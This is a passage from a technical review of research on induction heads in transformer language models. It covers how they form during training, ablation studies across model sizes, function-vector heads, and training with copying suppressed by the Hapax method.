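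The researchers used a technique they call "clamping", in which they fix part of the model's internal activity at its ideal value from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. If only one difficult part remains to be learned, the loss should fall smoothly. If the loss stays flat and then drops, several parts must still be developing together.

Fixing only the attention pattern of a previous-token head left the sudden drop largely unchanged. When the researchers supplied everything the first layer had to do, the change took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000 but was still sudden. The loss fell smoothly when the model had to learn only to copy the label, and almost smoothly when it had to learn only the second layer's matching. They concluded that the phase change occurs because the previous-token step, matching and copying develop together.

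A simple model shows why three parts can produce a sudden change. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the parts, and suppose that the circuit works perfectly when their product is 1. With the loss ½(1 − abc)², the rate at which training increases a is

(1 − abc) × bc

If a, b and c all start at 0.1, the rate for a is about 0.01. When they reach 0.5, it is about 0.22, or 22 times as fast. Growth in each part speeds up growth in the others, so a long plateau is followed by a sudden rise. But if b and c are fixed at 1, the rate for a is 1 − a, which is highest at the start and then declines, giving a smooth curve.

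Singh and colleagues also found that adding more kinds of images slowed down matching but not copying, while adding more labels slowed down copying but not matching. They suggest that a larger vocabulary might therefore delay induction heads in language models, which is another reason not to expect one formula to work for every model.

Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, found similar stages in models trained on artificial sequences of two to eight symbols. According to Aoyama and colleagues' summary, the models first gave every symbol the same probability. They then predicted symbols by how often each had appeared in the context, and only later by what had followed the current symbol earlier in the context. The second stage resembles the plateau in Singh and colleagues' experiment, where the model also uses the tokens in its context but can't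 yet select the relevant one.

### The mathematics of a minimal case

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, by Muşat and colleagues, derives such stages mathematically. The model receives N items, each followed by its label, then one of the items again, and must predict that item's label. It has two attention layers with one head each, and a final linear layer. If each item is a list of D numbers, the model has 28D² parameters, or about 115,000 when D is 64.

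The researchers proved that training can change these parameters in only 19 independent ways, regardless of D or N. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every update uses the exact average gradient over all possible data, and that no direction in the space of items, labels or positions is special. If the data look the same after any rotation, the average gradient must too. Only multiples of the identity matrix are unchanged by every rotation. Most weight blocks can therefore only grow or shrink as a whole, and the remaining ones can also strengthen a fixed link between the position of an item and that of its label. This gives 3 independent ways to change the first layer, 12 for the second and 4 for the output.

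In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large, one for each step of the circuit. The circuit formed slightly faster when the researchers allowed only these three to change, so the other 16 don't help it form.

For this three-number model, under some further assumptions, they proved that the parts always develop in the same order:

| Part | Order | Time, for large N |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the retrieved label to the output | First | Proportional to N |
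| Matching the query with the right item | Second | Proportional to N² |
| Attending to the previous token | Third | Proportional to N² |

At first, attention is spread over the whole context, so the correct label makes up only about 1/N of what the second head retrieves. This provides a weak training signal for copying. Matching depends on the information about each item stored at its label's position, which is also diluted by a factor of about N, so the signal for matching is proportional to 1/N². Once copying and matching are in place, the previous-token step receives a strong signal and develops quickly.

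This also suggests why smeared keys speed up the phase change. They supply a strong record of the previous token from the start, which should remove one of the two factors of N from the signal for matching.

### Why longer contexts can help or hurt

The theory seems to contradict the formula. Doubling the context length makes the heads take four times as long to form in the minimal task, but for web text the formula predicts that it reduces the number of updates needed to form them by 35%.

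The difference is mainly in what a longer context contains. Muşat and colleagues' task has exactly one relevant label, so extra pairs only make it harder to find. The model also learns from only one prediction per sequence, whatever its length. A model trained on ordinary text learns from a prediction at every position, and a longer context contains more useful repetition. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, lengthening the context from 64 to 2,048 tokens raises the frequency of repeats from 0.17 to 0.53 and their reliability from 0.07 to 0.17.

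The theory also assumes that every update uses the exact average gradient. Real training estimates the gradient from one batch, so more tokens per update can make the estimate more accurate. The theory therefore leaves out one of the main reasons why larger batches and longer contexts would help in practice.

Both effects probably occur in language models. As a context grows, the benefits of more repetition and better gradients level off, while finding the right earlier token keeps getting harder. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) found that longer contexts delay learning in a task much like Muşat and colleagues', where the model has to recall one pairing among many. Aoyama and colleagues saw signs of such a delay at their longest contexts, but stress that they don't know whether the difficulty of finding the right token caused it or whether the pattern is general. If the pattern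 is general, it would help explain why their formula predicts formation too early in the 2022 models.

### Which heads take on the role

It is easier to predict when an induction circuit will form than which heads will form it. In a transformer with three layers and one head per layer, any of the three pairs of heads could form the circuit. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested whether the starting weights determine which pair does. The simplest rule, that a pair forms the circuit when its own weights start out large, did not fully explain the results.

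*What Survives the Reset* (2026) shows the same unpredictability in models with 144 heads. In three ordinary training runs with different random seeds, 12 heads became induction heads, none of them in more than one run. The researchers then started training from a "donor" network already trained on 100 million words of English. Across three runs from the same donor, only four heads became induction heads, and three of them did so in every run.

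Models that started from the English donor also formed induction heads earlier. Their advantage over ordinary models in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) peaked at about 30%, when only they had such heads. This advantage shrank as the ordinary models formed their own heads, between about 15 and 30 million words of training text. Starting from a donor trained on sequences of parts of speech had a similar but smaller effect. Earlier training can thus influence when and where the heads form.

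Depth growth goes further and turns a small model into a large one. In October 2026, Kapl and colleagues reported growing a 4-layer transformer to 36 layers and about 3 billion parameters by repeatedly duplicating its middle four layers. After each duplication, the copied layers trained independently. Growth at first disrupted prefix matching, which recovered quickly.

The researchers traced the 12 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the final model back to four heads in the 4-layer model. Two of the four already had high scores before the first duplication, and ten of the 12 descended from them. The other two started with low scores, and their descendants became induction heads only later.

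The published schedule implies that the 4-layer stage lasted about 2,760 of the 42,400 training steps, or 6.5 billion of the 100 billion tokens. That is longer than the heads took to form in the 2022 models, so it is unsurprising that the small network already had some induction heads when it started to grow.

In this model, the large network's induction heads are mostly the small network's heads, copied and trained further. This is partly because duplicating a layer also duplicates its heads. The remaining training could have changed the copies, but many kept their role. Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each type at this size, so it is unclear how much the pattern would vary between runs.

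An ordinary 36-layer model trained on the same data also formed induction heads, though it was not built from a smaller model and its heads lacked the repeating pattern across layers. When induction heads appear in both a small and a large model that started from separate random weights, as in the 2022 study, the resemblance must come from what the models have in common, such as their data, architecture and training method.

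## Removing induction heads from trained models

Ablating induction heads tests whether a trained model relies on them. The results depend partly on the model's size, but more on which kind of in-context learning the researchers measure.

### One head at a time in small models

Olsson and colleagues ran ablations in small models and called them by far their strongest evidence for those models. At every checkpoint, they removed one attention head at a time and recalculated the token-loss difference.

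A head's output can affect both where later heads attend and what they copy. To isolate the second effect, the team ran each text through the model twice. In the first run, they recorded every head's attention weights. In the second, they set one head's output to zero and made the other heads use the recorded weights. Later heads therefore attended to the same positions as before and lost only the information that the removed head had passed on for copying.

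A previous-token head mainly affects where the induction head attends, and the recorded attention weights preserve that effect. Removing the previous-token head should therefore change little in this test, even though the circuit can't work without it. As a result, the test attributes both heads' contributions to the induction head.

Attention-only models suit the method well. Apart from a rescaling by layer normalization, their logits are a sum of terms from the heads and one term from the current token. The current token's term doesn't depend on earlier text, so all in-context learning must come from the heads, and removing a head subtracts its terms. In these models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the token-loss difference from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

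Removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th. Removing a head that stores common word pairs might raise these to 3.3 and 2.8. The loss rises less at the 500th token because an induction head can often supply a pair that has already occurred in the text. The model is now worse at both positions, yet its token-loss difference has grown from 0.4 to 0.5. This difference measures how much the model gains from context, which can increase when its other knowledge gets worse.

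In models with MLP layers, Olsson and colleagues considered the evidence for the majority claim only suggestive. In-context learning in these models can also come from interactions between heads and MLPs, so the effects of individual heads can't simply be added together. Removing a head might break an MLP just by shifting its usual inputs, which would make the head look more important than it is. An MLP might also use two heads but work reasonably well with either one, so removing one at a time would make both look unimportant. The same can happen with induction heads that do similar work.

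The team left some exceptions unexplained. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head changed the token-loss difference in the opposite direction from removing the others. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that developed in the second half of training was not an induction head, but removing it had an effect similar to reversing the phase change.

### Repeated sequences in models of up to 3 billion parameters

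Removing all the induction heads together prevents some from compensating for the loss of others. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) did this in three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

They used sequences of random tokens in which the literal induction rule is ambiguous. A sequence might mix the chunks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a" in random order. "c" comes before "a" in the second chunk and before "b" in the third. A head that attends equally to everything that has followed "c" can't tell which comes next, so it must also use the tokens before "c". In a harder version, the chunks themselves formed larger repeating groups.

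All three intact models learned to predict these sequences from context. When the researchers set the output of every induction head to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little or no effect.

The two smaller models evidently had no other way to do the task. The largest may have had another way, or it may have kept some heads that do induction but scored too low to count as induction heads. Three models from one family are too few to show whether larger models generally depend less on these heads.

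In a smaller ablation, the researchers removed one previous-token head from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and examined an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick those from the right kind of chunk. Removing the previous-token head from the minimal two-head circuit should stop the matching altogether, so other heads in this model must supply enough information for basic matching, while the previous-token head also passes on information about the wider context.

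This is strong evidence that induction heads help predict repeated sequences, including ones that need more than the literal rule. But the task consists entirely of repetition, so the result gives little idea of how much the heads contribute to predicting ordinary text or learning from worked examples.

### Early tests on few-shot tasks

Researchers first looked at few-shot learning in much larger models. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal and colleagues studied OPT-66B, an open Meta model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. They tested it on 14 tasks, including question answering and commonsense reasoning, with zero, one or five examples in the prompt.

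Removing each head separately would have taken too much compute, so they estimated its importance from gradients:

importance = average of |a · ∂L/∂a|

where a is the head's output and L is the loss on the correct answer. The product approximates how much the loss would change if the output became zero. They then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. Average accuracy barely changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. Removing 20% of the MLPs as well as 70% of the heads lowered average accuracy without examples by only 5 percentage points.

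To see whether the important heads were induction heads, the team added up the prefix-matching scores of the remaining heads at each step. The total stayed high after they removed the least important 20% of heads and fell steeply only after they had removed 40%. Unimportant heads therefore tended to have low scores. The heads that mattered for few-shot prompts also generally had higher scores than those that mattered for prompts without examples.

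The evidence is an overlap between two rankings of heads, and Bansal and colleagues never removed only the induction heads. Their results give some reason to doubt that the model's accuracy depends on these heads. As the share of heads removed rose from 40% to 70%, the model quickly lost prefix-matching capacity while its accuracy held up, although the comparison is rough because the two curves rank the heads slightly differently. The team concluded that induction heads can do more than copy, but that other heads can too.

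Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They ranked each model's heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% (about 10 or 31 heads in Llama-3-8B) with averages from other text. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

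One task labeled four-letter sequences "Foo" if two letters alternated, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if the letters were random. Another labeled pairs of words by their categories. For example, a fruit and an animal got one label, and a piece of furniture and a profession got the other. For the two-label version, the researchers left out examples that shared a word with the query in the same category, so matching identical words wouldn't help. The table shows percent accuracy with 10 examples for two labels and 20 for four.

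| Model and task | Intact | Without top 1% | Without random 1% | Without top 3% | Without random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, alternating letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, alternating letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
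| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy with two labels and 25% with four. Removing induction heads that made up 3% of Llama-3-8B's heads brought its accuracy on the letter tasks close to guessing, while removing random heads did far less damage. The larger model generally lost less accuracy, especially with two labels.

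The pattern was similar in standard language tasks. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 1% of heads cut this improvement by 64% when the model judged whether a sentence was subjective, while removing random heads cut it by 12%. After the same removal of top heads, the model was worse at judging whether a film review was positive with examples than without them. For detecting hate speech, however, removing induction heads was no more harmful than removing random ones.

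They also tried a more targeted intervention, which left the heads in place but blocked the attention pattern expected of induction. In the letter task, the heads could not attend to tokens that had followed an earlier label, line break or colon. Blocking the pattern in the top 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B lowered accuracy to 65.3%, nearly as far as removing them did. In InternLM2-20B, blocking it in the top 3% lowered accuracy to 61.2%, further than removal did. A blocked head still has to attend to other tokens, so it may add misleading information, whereas an average output would be fairly neutral.

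Crosbie and Shutova point out that removal experiments can't show whether induction heads are the only mechanism involved. The heads they removed could have had a second function.

### Heads that encode the task

Function-vector heads might do that second job. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) identified these heads in models with 6 to 70 billion parameters.

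Their method can be illustrated with a prompt that translates English words into French:

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct pairs, such as "sea → mer" and "bread → pain", and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers, giving pairs such as "sea → pain" and "bread → mer", so that the examples no longer demonstrate translation.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt ending in "dog →", but replace one head's output with its average from the first step.
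4. Measure how much this raises the probability of "chien".

A head's function-vector score is this increase averaged over many prompts and tasks. The average output comes from prompts with many different final words, so it can't contain the specific answer for "dog". If it makes "chien" more likely, it must carry something more general, such as an instruction to translate into French.

Adding together the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a function vector for the task. Todd and colleagues inserted this vector about a third of the way through the model's layers while it processed a prompt with no examples. Over six tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of Llama 2 70B from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the models answered correctly when given ten examples.

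The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When the researchers asked GPT-J to continue a sentence about what a word means, it gave the word's opposite in 55% of cases with the antonym vector and 1.5% without it.

Function-vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. Induction heads would often attend there too, because the prompt ends with an arrow and each earlier answer also follows an arrow. The literal induction rule would then copy an earlier answer, such as "mer", which is wrong for "dog". A head attending to the same answers could instead pass on what they have in common. However, Todd and colleagues found that not all of the function-vector heads they identified show the induction pattern on other text with repeated tokens.

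### What few-shot accuracy depends on

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They calculated function-vector scores on one set of tasks and measured the effects of ablation on 19 others, with 100 prompts for each.

Yin and Steinhardt scored the attention heads in 12 models for induction and for function vectors, and treated the top 2% on each score as the induction heads and the function-vector heads. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. The scores were nevertheless related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

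In their first round of ablations, Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores or the highest function-vector scores, from 1% to 20% of all heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, in line with Crosbie and Shutova. But the more heads they removed, the more the induction and function-vector sets overlapped.

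They therefore repeated the test with what they call exclusion. When removing induction heads, they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind of head had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy.

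For the token-loss difference, however, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in the models with at least 345 million parameters, even with exclusion. This gap shrank as the models grew. In the smallest models, neither removal had a clearly larger effect than removing random heads.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the 2022 ablations, in which induction heads had a large effect in models with as few as two layers. Differences in method could help explain the discrepancy. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the top 2% of 48 heads is a single head. Yin and Steinhardt also let attention change after each ablation, replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros, and tested models that had trained on about 30 times as many tokens as the 2022 models.

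The two measures have different scales, which limits comparisons between them. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) compared ablation damage on two other scores of Pythia and related models, but withdrew the comparison. A few ablations did extreme damage, so after standard rescaling the comparison mostly reflected whichever score had the larger effect. Yin and Steinhardt's main finding avoids this problem because it compares different heads on the same measure. It shows that the ranking of the two kinds of head reverses between the two measures, but not that induction heads matter, say, twice as much for one measure as for the other.

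### Whether the test spares the best induction heads

Excluding heads that score high for function vectors could bias the result by leaving the most capable induction heads in place. The majority claim is about heads that match and copy loosely as well as literally, and such heads might also score high for function vectors. If so, the test would remove mainly heads limited to literal copying, and a small effect on translation or antonyms would be unsurprising.

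The small overlap between the two groups of heads weakens this objection. In the seven models where the groups share no heads, the exclusion doesn't change which heads are removed when the top 2% of induction heads are targeted. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, so a 15% overlap would spare only three. The test therefore removes nearly all of the strongest literal induction heads.

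The objection is stronger for looser matching, which the prefix-matching score doesn't measure. A head at the 92nd percentile for prefix matching on random tokens could be the model's best at matching categories or meanings, and an ablation that excludes heads with high function-vector scores would spare it if it also had a high score. The function-vector score measures information about the task as a whole, not loose copying of a particular answer, but one head could do both, and removing it would disable both.

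Determining whether a head matters as an induction head or as a function-vector head would require an intervention that blocks its matching but preserves its information about the task. Crosbie and Shutova's targeted blocking comes close, but in their letter task it blocked attention to the example labels, where a function-vector head would get its information. Their result is therefore compatible with either role.

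Overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads probably doesn't fully explain Crosbie and Shutova's results either. If Llama-3-8B resembles the 12 models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, only a few of the ten heads whose removal cut accuracy from 91.3% to 59.7% would be function-vector heads. The kind of task may matter more. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the correct label usually appears several times in the prompt, so the model can find a similar example and copy its label. Yin and Steinhardt class 32 of their 45 tasks as "abstractive", and in most of those, such as translating a new word, the model can't copy the answer. Induction heads could be important when copying works and nearly irrelevant when it doesn't.

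### How the two kinds of head are related

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked both kinds of head through eight training checkpoints of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared near step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2 billion tokens). Function-vector heads appeared near step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens) and continued to strengthen until the end of training.

Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, well before there were strong function-vector heads, and then kept rising. This is compatible with induction heads producing the first improvement and function-vector heads taking over later.

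Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no heads that changed in the other direction. They offer two possible explanations.

One explanation is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. On this account, a model learns the simpler induction operation first, and some heads later switch to an operation that works better on few-shot tasks. This fits the direction of the change, the location of function-vector heads in deeper layers, and the small effect of removing pure induction heads from trained models. It doesn't account for function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training.

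The other explanation is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else. Their induction scores would then fall because their attention serves more than one purpose, and they might always keep some induction ability. But if function vectors depended on this combination, heads with little induction ability should matter less. Removing such heads substantially lowered few-shot accuracy, which Yin and Steinhardt consider a significant problem for this explanation.

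Both explanations are conjectures, and researchers can't tell which is right by ablating a finished model. If the first is right, induction heads could be essential for developing few-shot learning even though a trained model hardly needs them for it. Researchers can test this by suppressing copying during training.

### Heads that copy whole words

The 2022 paper gave an example of a head that helps to translate, which suggested that the same heads might do both literal copying and translation. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht and colleagues tested this in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that mostly separate heads do the two tasks.

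Their method uses words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which might be split into "w", "ax" and "wing". The model reads a random sequence that ends with this word, then the same sequence again. Just before the word is due to reappear, a token induction head should promote "w". If a head also makes "ax" more likely one step later, it is probably carrying the whole word. The researchers measured this by transferring one head's output from that run to another, in which the first half of the prompt contained different tokens. They call the heads with the largest effects concept induction heads.

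These heads attend to the last token of a word, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word. They overlapped little with the token induction heads, although a few heads performed both functions to some degree.

The team then gave the models a list of ten words and had them produce a second list with the translation, synonym or opposite of each one. They also tested exact copying of English words and of random tokens. Results for Llama 2 7B were as follows:

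| Task | Without concept induction heads | Without token induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translations, synonyms and antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Accuracy collapses |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

A model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can copy them token by token or by meaning. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly. In Pythia 6.9B, the effects of removing token induction heads were less clear. The separation between the effects of the two ablations was also weaker, though still present, for single-token words.

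With 32 token induction heads removed, models that were supposed to copy a sentence exactly began to paraphrase it. Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Without these heads, the model could still access the text's meaning but had partly lost access to the exact wording.

Whether this counts against the majority claim depends on the definition of an induction head. Under the 2022 definition, which requires copying random tokens, most concept induction heads don't qualify, so their contribution counts against the claim. But they find the relevant place in the earlier text and copy what comes next, which is close to the fuzzy rule that Olsson and colleagues proposed. The ablations show that these heads matter for translation, but not whether they find the right word through the same kind of circuit as in a two-layer model. The 2022 hypothesis requires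 the same or a similar mechanism.

### The four claims at different sizes

Ablation adds little to the presence claim, since researchers have to find the heads before they can remove them. It bears on timing only in the small models from 2022, where the team repeated the ablations throughout training and found that the heads began to matter at the start of the phase change. For the other two claims, the evidence varies with both size and measure:

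| Models | Measure | Contribution | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only, up to 6 layers | Token-loss difference | Supported | Supported |
| With MLPs, up to 6 layers | Token-loss difference | Supported | Suggestive evidence |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 3 billion parameters | Predicting repeated sequences | Supported | Supported for this task in the two smaller models |
| 345 million to 7 billion parameters | Token-loss difference | Supported | Not established |
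| Over 1 billion, up to 7 billion parameters | Few-shot accuracy, mostly on tasks that need new answers | Little or none from pure induction heads | Evidence against |
| Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B | Few-shot accuracy with labels to copy | Supported | Not established |
| OPT-66B | Few-shot accuracy | Indirect evidence only | Not tested |

Whether induction heads produce most of the token-loss difference remains open. Removing them affects it more than removing function-vector heads does, but many other components could also contribute. The gap between the two types of head shrinks in larger models, which is a reason not to extrapolate from small ones.

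Even a large effect would need careful interpretation. Suppose a model's token-loss difference is 0.4 nats, and removing either its induction heads or its previous-token heads lowers it to 0.1. By this measure, each group produces 75% of the difference, because each depends on the other. If two groups could replace each other, removing either one might have no effect. An ablation measures how much a model loses without certain heads, which equals their share of the total only when contributions are additive. This is roughly true of attention-only models with fixed attention patterns, where the majority claim has its best support, but not of the large models the claim was meant to explain.

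## Training models with copying suppressed

Ablating heads in a trained model cannot show what the model needed while it was learning. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that few-shot learning grew out of induction heads that later switched to encoding the task. If so, removing the remaining induction heads would do no more harm than if few-shot learning had never depended on induction heads. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to prevent the phase change during training and see which abilities still develop.

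### Removing the incentive to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, first tried to suppress induction heads directly by adding a penalty for prefix-matching attention to the training loss. When they calculated the penalty on random sequences, the model dropped the pattern there but still used it in ordinary text. When they calculated it on the training text, prefix-matching scores fell, but the model could still copy random sequences by attending one position away from the usual one. They also reset any head to random weights when its score passed 0.3, but a model with 160 million parameters then formed about three times as many induction heads as usual.

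As long as the training text rewarded copying, the model learned to copy, sometimes with an attention pattern that the standard test would miss. The researchers therefore changed the reward with a method called Hapax, after "hapax legomena", the linguists' term for words that occur only once in a text. Hapax drops the loss on every token that completes a pair of neighbouring tokens already seen in the same context. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat", it drops the loss on the second "cat" and the second "sat". It keeps the loss on the second "The", because no earlier "The" followed a full stop. The model still reads the tokens whose loss is dropped but gets no training signal for predicting them.

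Şahin and colleagues trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with Hapax. Both used Pythia's design and settings and started from the same random weights. Hapax excluded 13.2 billion tokens, or 31.7% of the total, from the loss.

The rule removes the reward for copying and also gives the model a reason to avoid repetition. If "cat" occurs again and a new token follows it, the loss on that token still counts, so copying what followed last time is always wrong on the tokens that count. In Aoyama and colleagues' terms, the reliability of repeats is zero.

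### How much copying remained

At the end of training, the Hapax model was 66% less accurate in relative terms than the normal model at continuing a repeated random sequence. The phase change also disappeared. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads reached prefix-matching scores above 0.8 in a sudden early spike. In the Hapax model, only one head passed 0.8, and its score rose gradually over about 1,800 steps.

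Because dropping nearly a third of the training signal might weaken any ability, the researchers trained a third model as a control, which dropped the same number of tokens from each context, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, it copied random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the Hapax model. The loss of copying therefore depends on which tokens Hapax drops, not how many. The control run ended at 5,000 steps, so it covers the phase change but not the few-shot results at the end of training.

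These figures also suggest that some copying came back. The Hapax model was 86% less accurate than the normal one at 5,000 steps but 66% less accurate at the end. If the normal model's accuracy stayed near 94%, the Hapax model's rose from 13% to about 32%.

Some weaker prefix-matching heads also remained, though many of them no longer copied. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the Hapax model, six made the correct token less likely, compared with two of the top ten in the normal model. Şahin and colleagues suggest that previous-token heads still form because they are useful for other purposes, such as joining the fragments of a word, and that later heads then use the information they record about preceding tokens. To test this, they took the output of a layer with a previous-token head from the normal model and inserted it into an untrained network. The highest prefix-matching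 score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, which shows that random weights can produce a slight tendency to match.

### Few-shot accuracy without the phase change

The main test used 34 tasks that require the model to produce an answer instead of picking one out of the input. Each prompt contained five worked examples. Some tasks have few possible answers. One asks which instrument a musician plays and has only four possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which no example had the same answer as the query. The table gives percent accuracy.

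| Tasks | Normal | Hapax | Normal, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitalisation (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

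The two models nearly tied overall in the ordinary version, but their results differed by task. The Hapax model did far worse on the three sentence-level tasks, which involve news topics, sentiment and commonsense questions. On sentiment, it was right 17.4% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the normal model. On the other 31 tasks, the Hapax model was slightly ahead, averaging 20.4% against 18.8%.

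The normal model's lead on sentence-level tasks seems to come mostly from copying labels from the few-shot examples. When the examples never contained the answer, its accuracy on these tasks fell from 39.2% to 4.7%.

However, excluding the answer gives the Hapax model an advantage, because repeating a label is then always wrong and it was trained to avoid repeating. The sentiment task has only two labels, so with the answer excluded, all five examples carry the wrong label. A larger Hapax model, with 2.8 billion parameters, scored 86.7% in that version but only 28.8% in the ordinary one, where guessing would give 50%. A model that tended to choose the less frequent label in the examples would show this pattern. The overall result of 22.1% against 15.1% is therefore weak evidence that Hapax improves few-shot learning.

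The evidence that few-shot learning survives is much stronger. The Hapax model scored 78.2% at putting verbs into the past tense (compared with 55.3% for the normal model), 76.6% at forming plurals (compared with 63.9%) and 42.3% at naming capital cities (compared with 29.6%). Avoiding repetition might prevent some wrong answers, but it can't produce the name of a capital. Accuracy on most tasks also rose when the prompt contained five examples instead of one, so the model was using the examples and not just its stored knowledge.

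The timing of few-shot learning suggests the same conclusion. Şahin and colleagues trained two more pairs of models from different random seeds. With the answer excluded, normal and Hapax models both stayed below 3% accuracy until step 3,000, or about 6.3 billion tokens, and then improved together. The normal models' token-loss difference had peaked about 3 billion tokens earlier, at step 1,600, so even in normal training this kind of few-shot learning did not appear during the phase change. Yin and Steinhardt saw few-shot accuracy begin to rise when induction heads formed, and label copying might explain part of that early rise.

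### What this does to the stepping-stone conjecture

Function-vector heads still developed in the Hapax model, and ablating them lowered its few-shot accuracy. Neither these heads nor the few-shot learning they support seems to require the usual phase change.

They may still depend on it to develop in a normal model. Removing the two strongest previous-token heads brought the normal model's accuracy to nearly zero but did much less damage to the Hapax model, which suggests that the two models reach similar few-shot accuracy in partly different ways. Yin and Steinhardt's data suggest that some induction heads may turn into function-vector heads in normal training, though Hapax shows that a model can do without this route.

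It also doesn't show what would happen with no copying at all. The researchers trained a stricter version that treated tokens with similar embeddings as the same, such as "National" with and without a space before it. This version dropped 52.5% of the tokens, and accuracy on random sequences fell by 89%. Few-shot accuracy fell too, to 10.9% in the ordinary version of the tasks and 12.8% with the answer excluded, although translation improved to 7.9%. The stricter version had no random-masking control, so the decline might come from the loss of copying or from the loss of more than half of the training signal.

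The 2.8-billion-parameter comparison gave similar results to the main one. The Hapax model scored 25.2% against the normal model's 23.0%, and 30.3% against 18.4% with the answer excluded. It again did worse on sentence-level tasks in the ordinary version, scoring 23.2% against 41.2%.

The detailed results come from one seed. The two extra pairs of runs showed the same contrast, though they were not exact repeats because they used different hardware and numerical precision. Eight and nine heads passed 0.8 in the normal models, compared with one and two in the Hapax models. All of these models also do poorly on many of the tasks, with translation accuracy of 4% to 6%, so the experiment provides little evidence about few-shot abilities that appear only in much larger models.

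### What token-loss difference measures

The Hapax models show no in-context learning by the 2022 measure. In the two extra pairs of runs, the normal models' token-loss difference peaked at 0.45 nats and settled at 0.42, close to the value in Anthropic's models. In the Hapax models, it stayed near zero until about step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning they predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. Yet the main Hapax model did most of the few-shot tasks about as well as the normal one.

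More tokens complete an earlier pair around the 500th position than around the 50th, because many more pairs have already occurred by then. The Hapax models had no training signal for these tokens and learned not to expect the repetition, so the negative value doesn't mean that they ignore the context.

Şahin and colleagues therefore recalculated the measure using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The normal model's sudden jump disappeared. Its token-loss difference rose gradually and was not clearly distinguishable from the Hapax model's.

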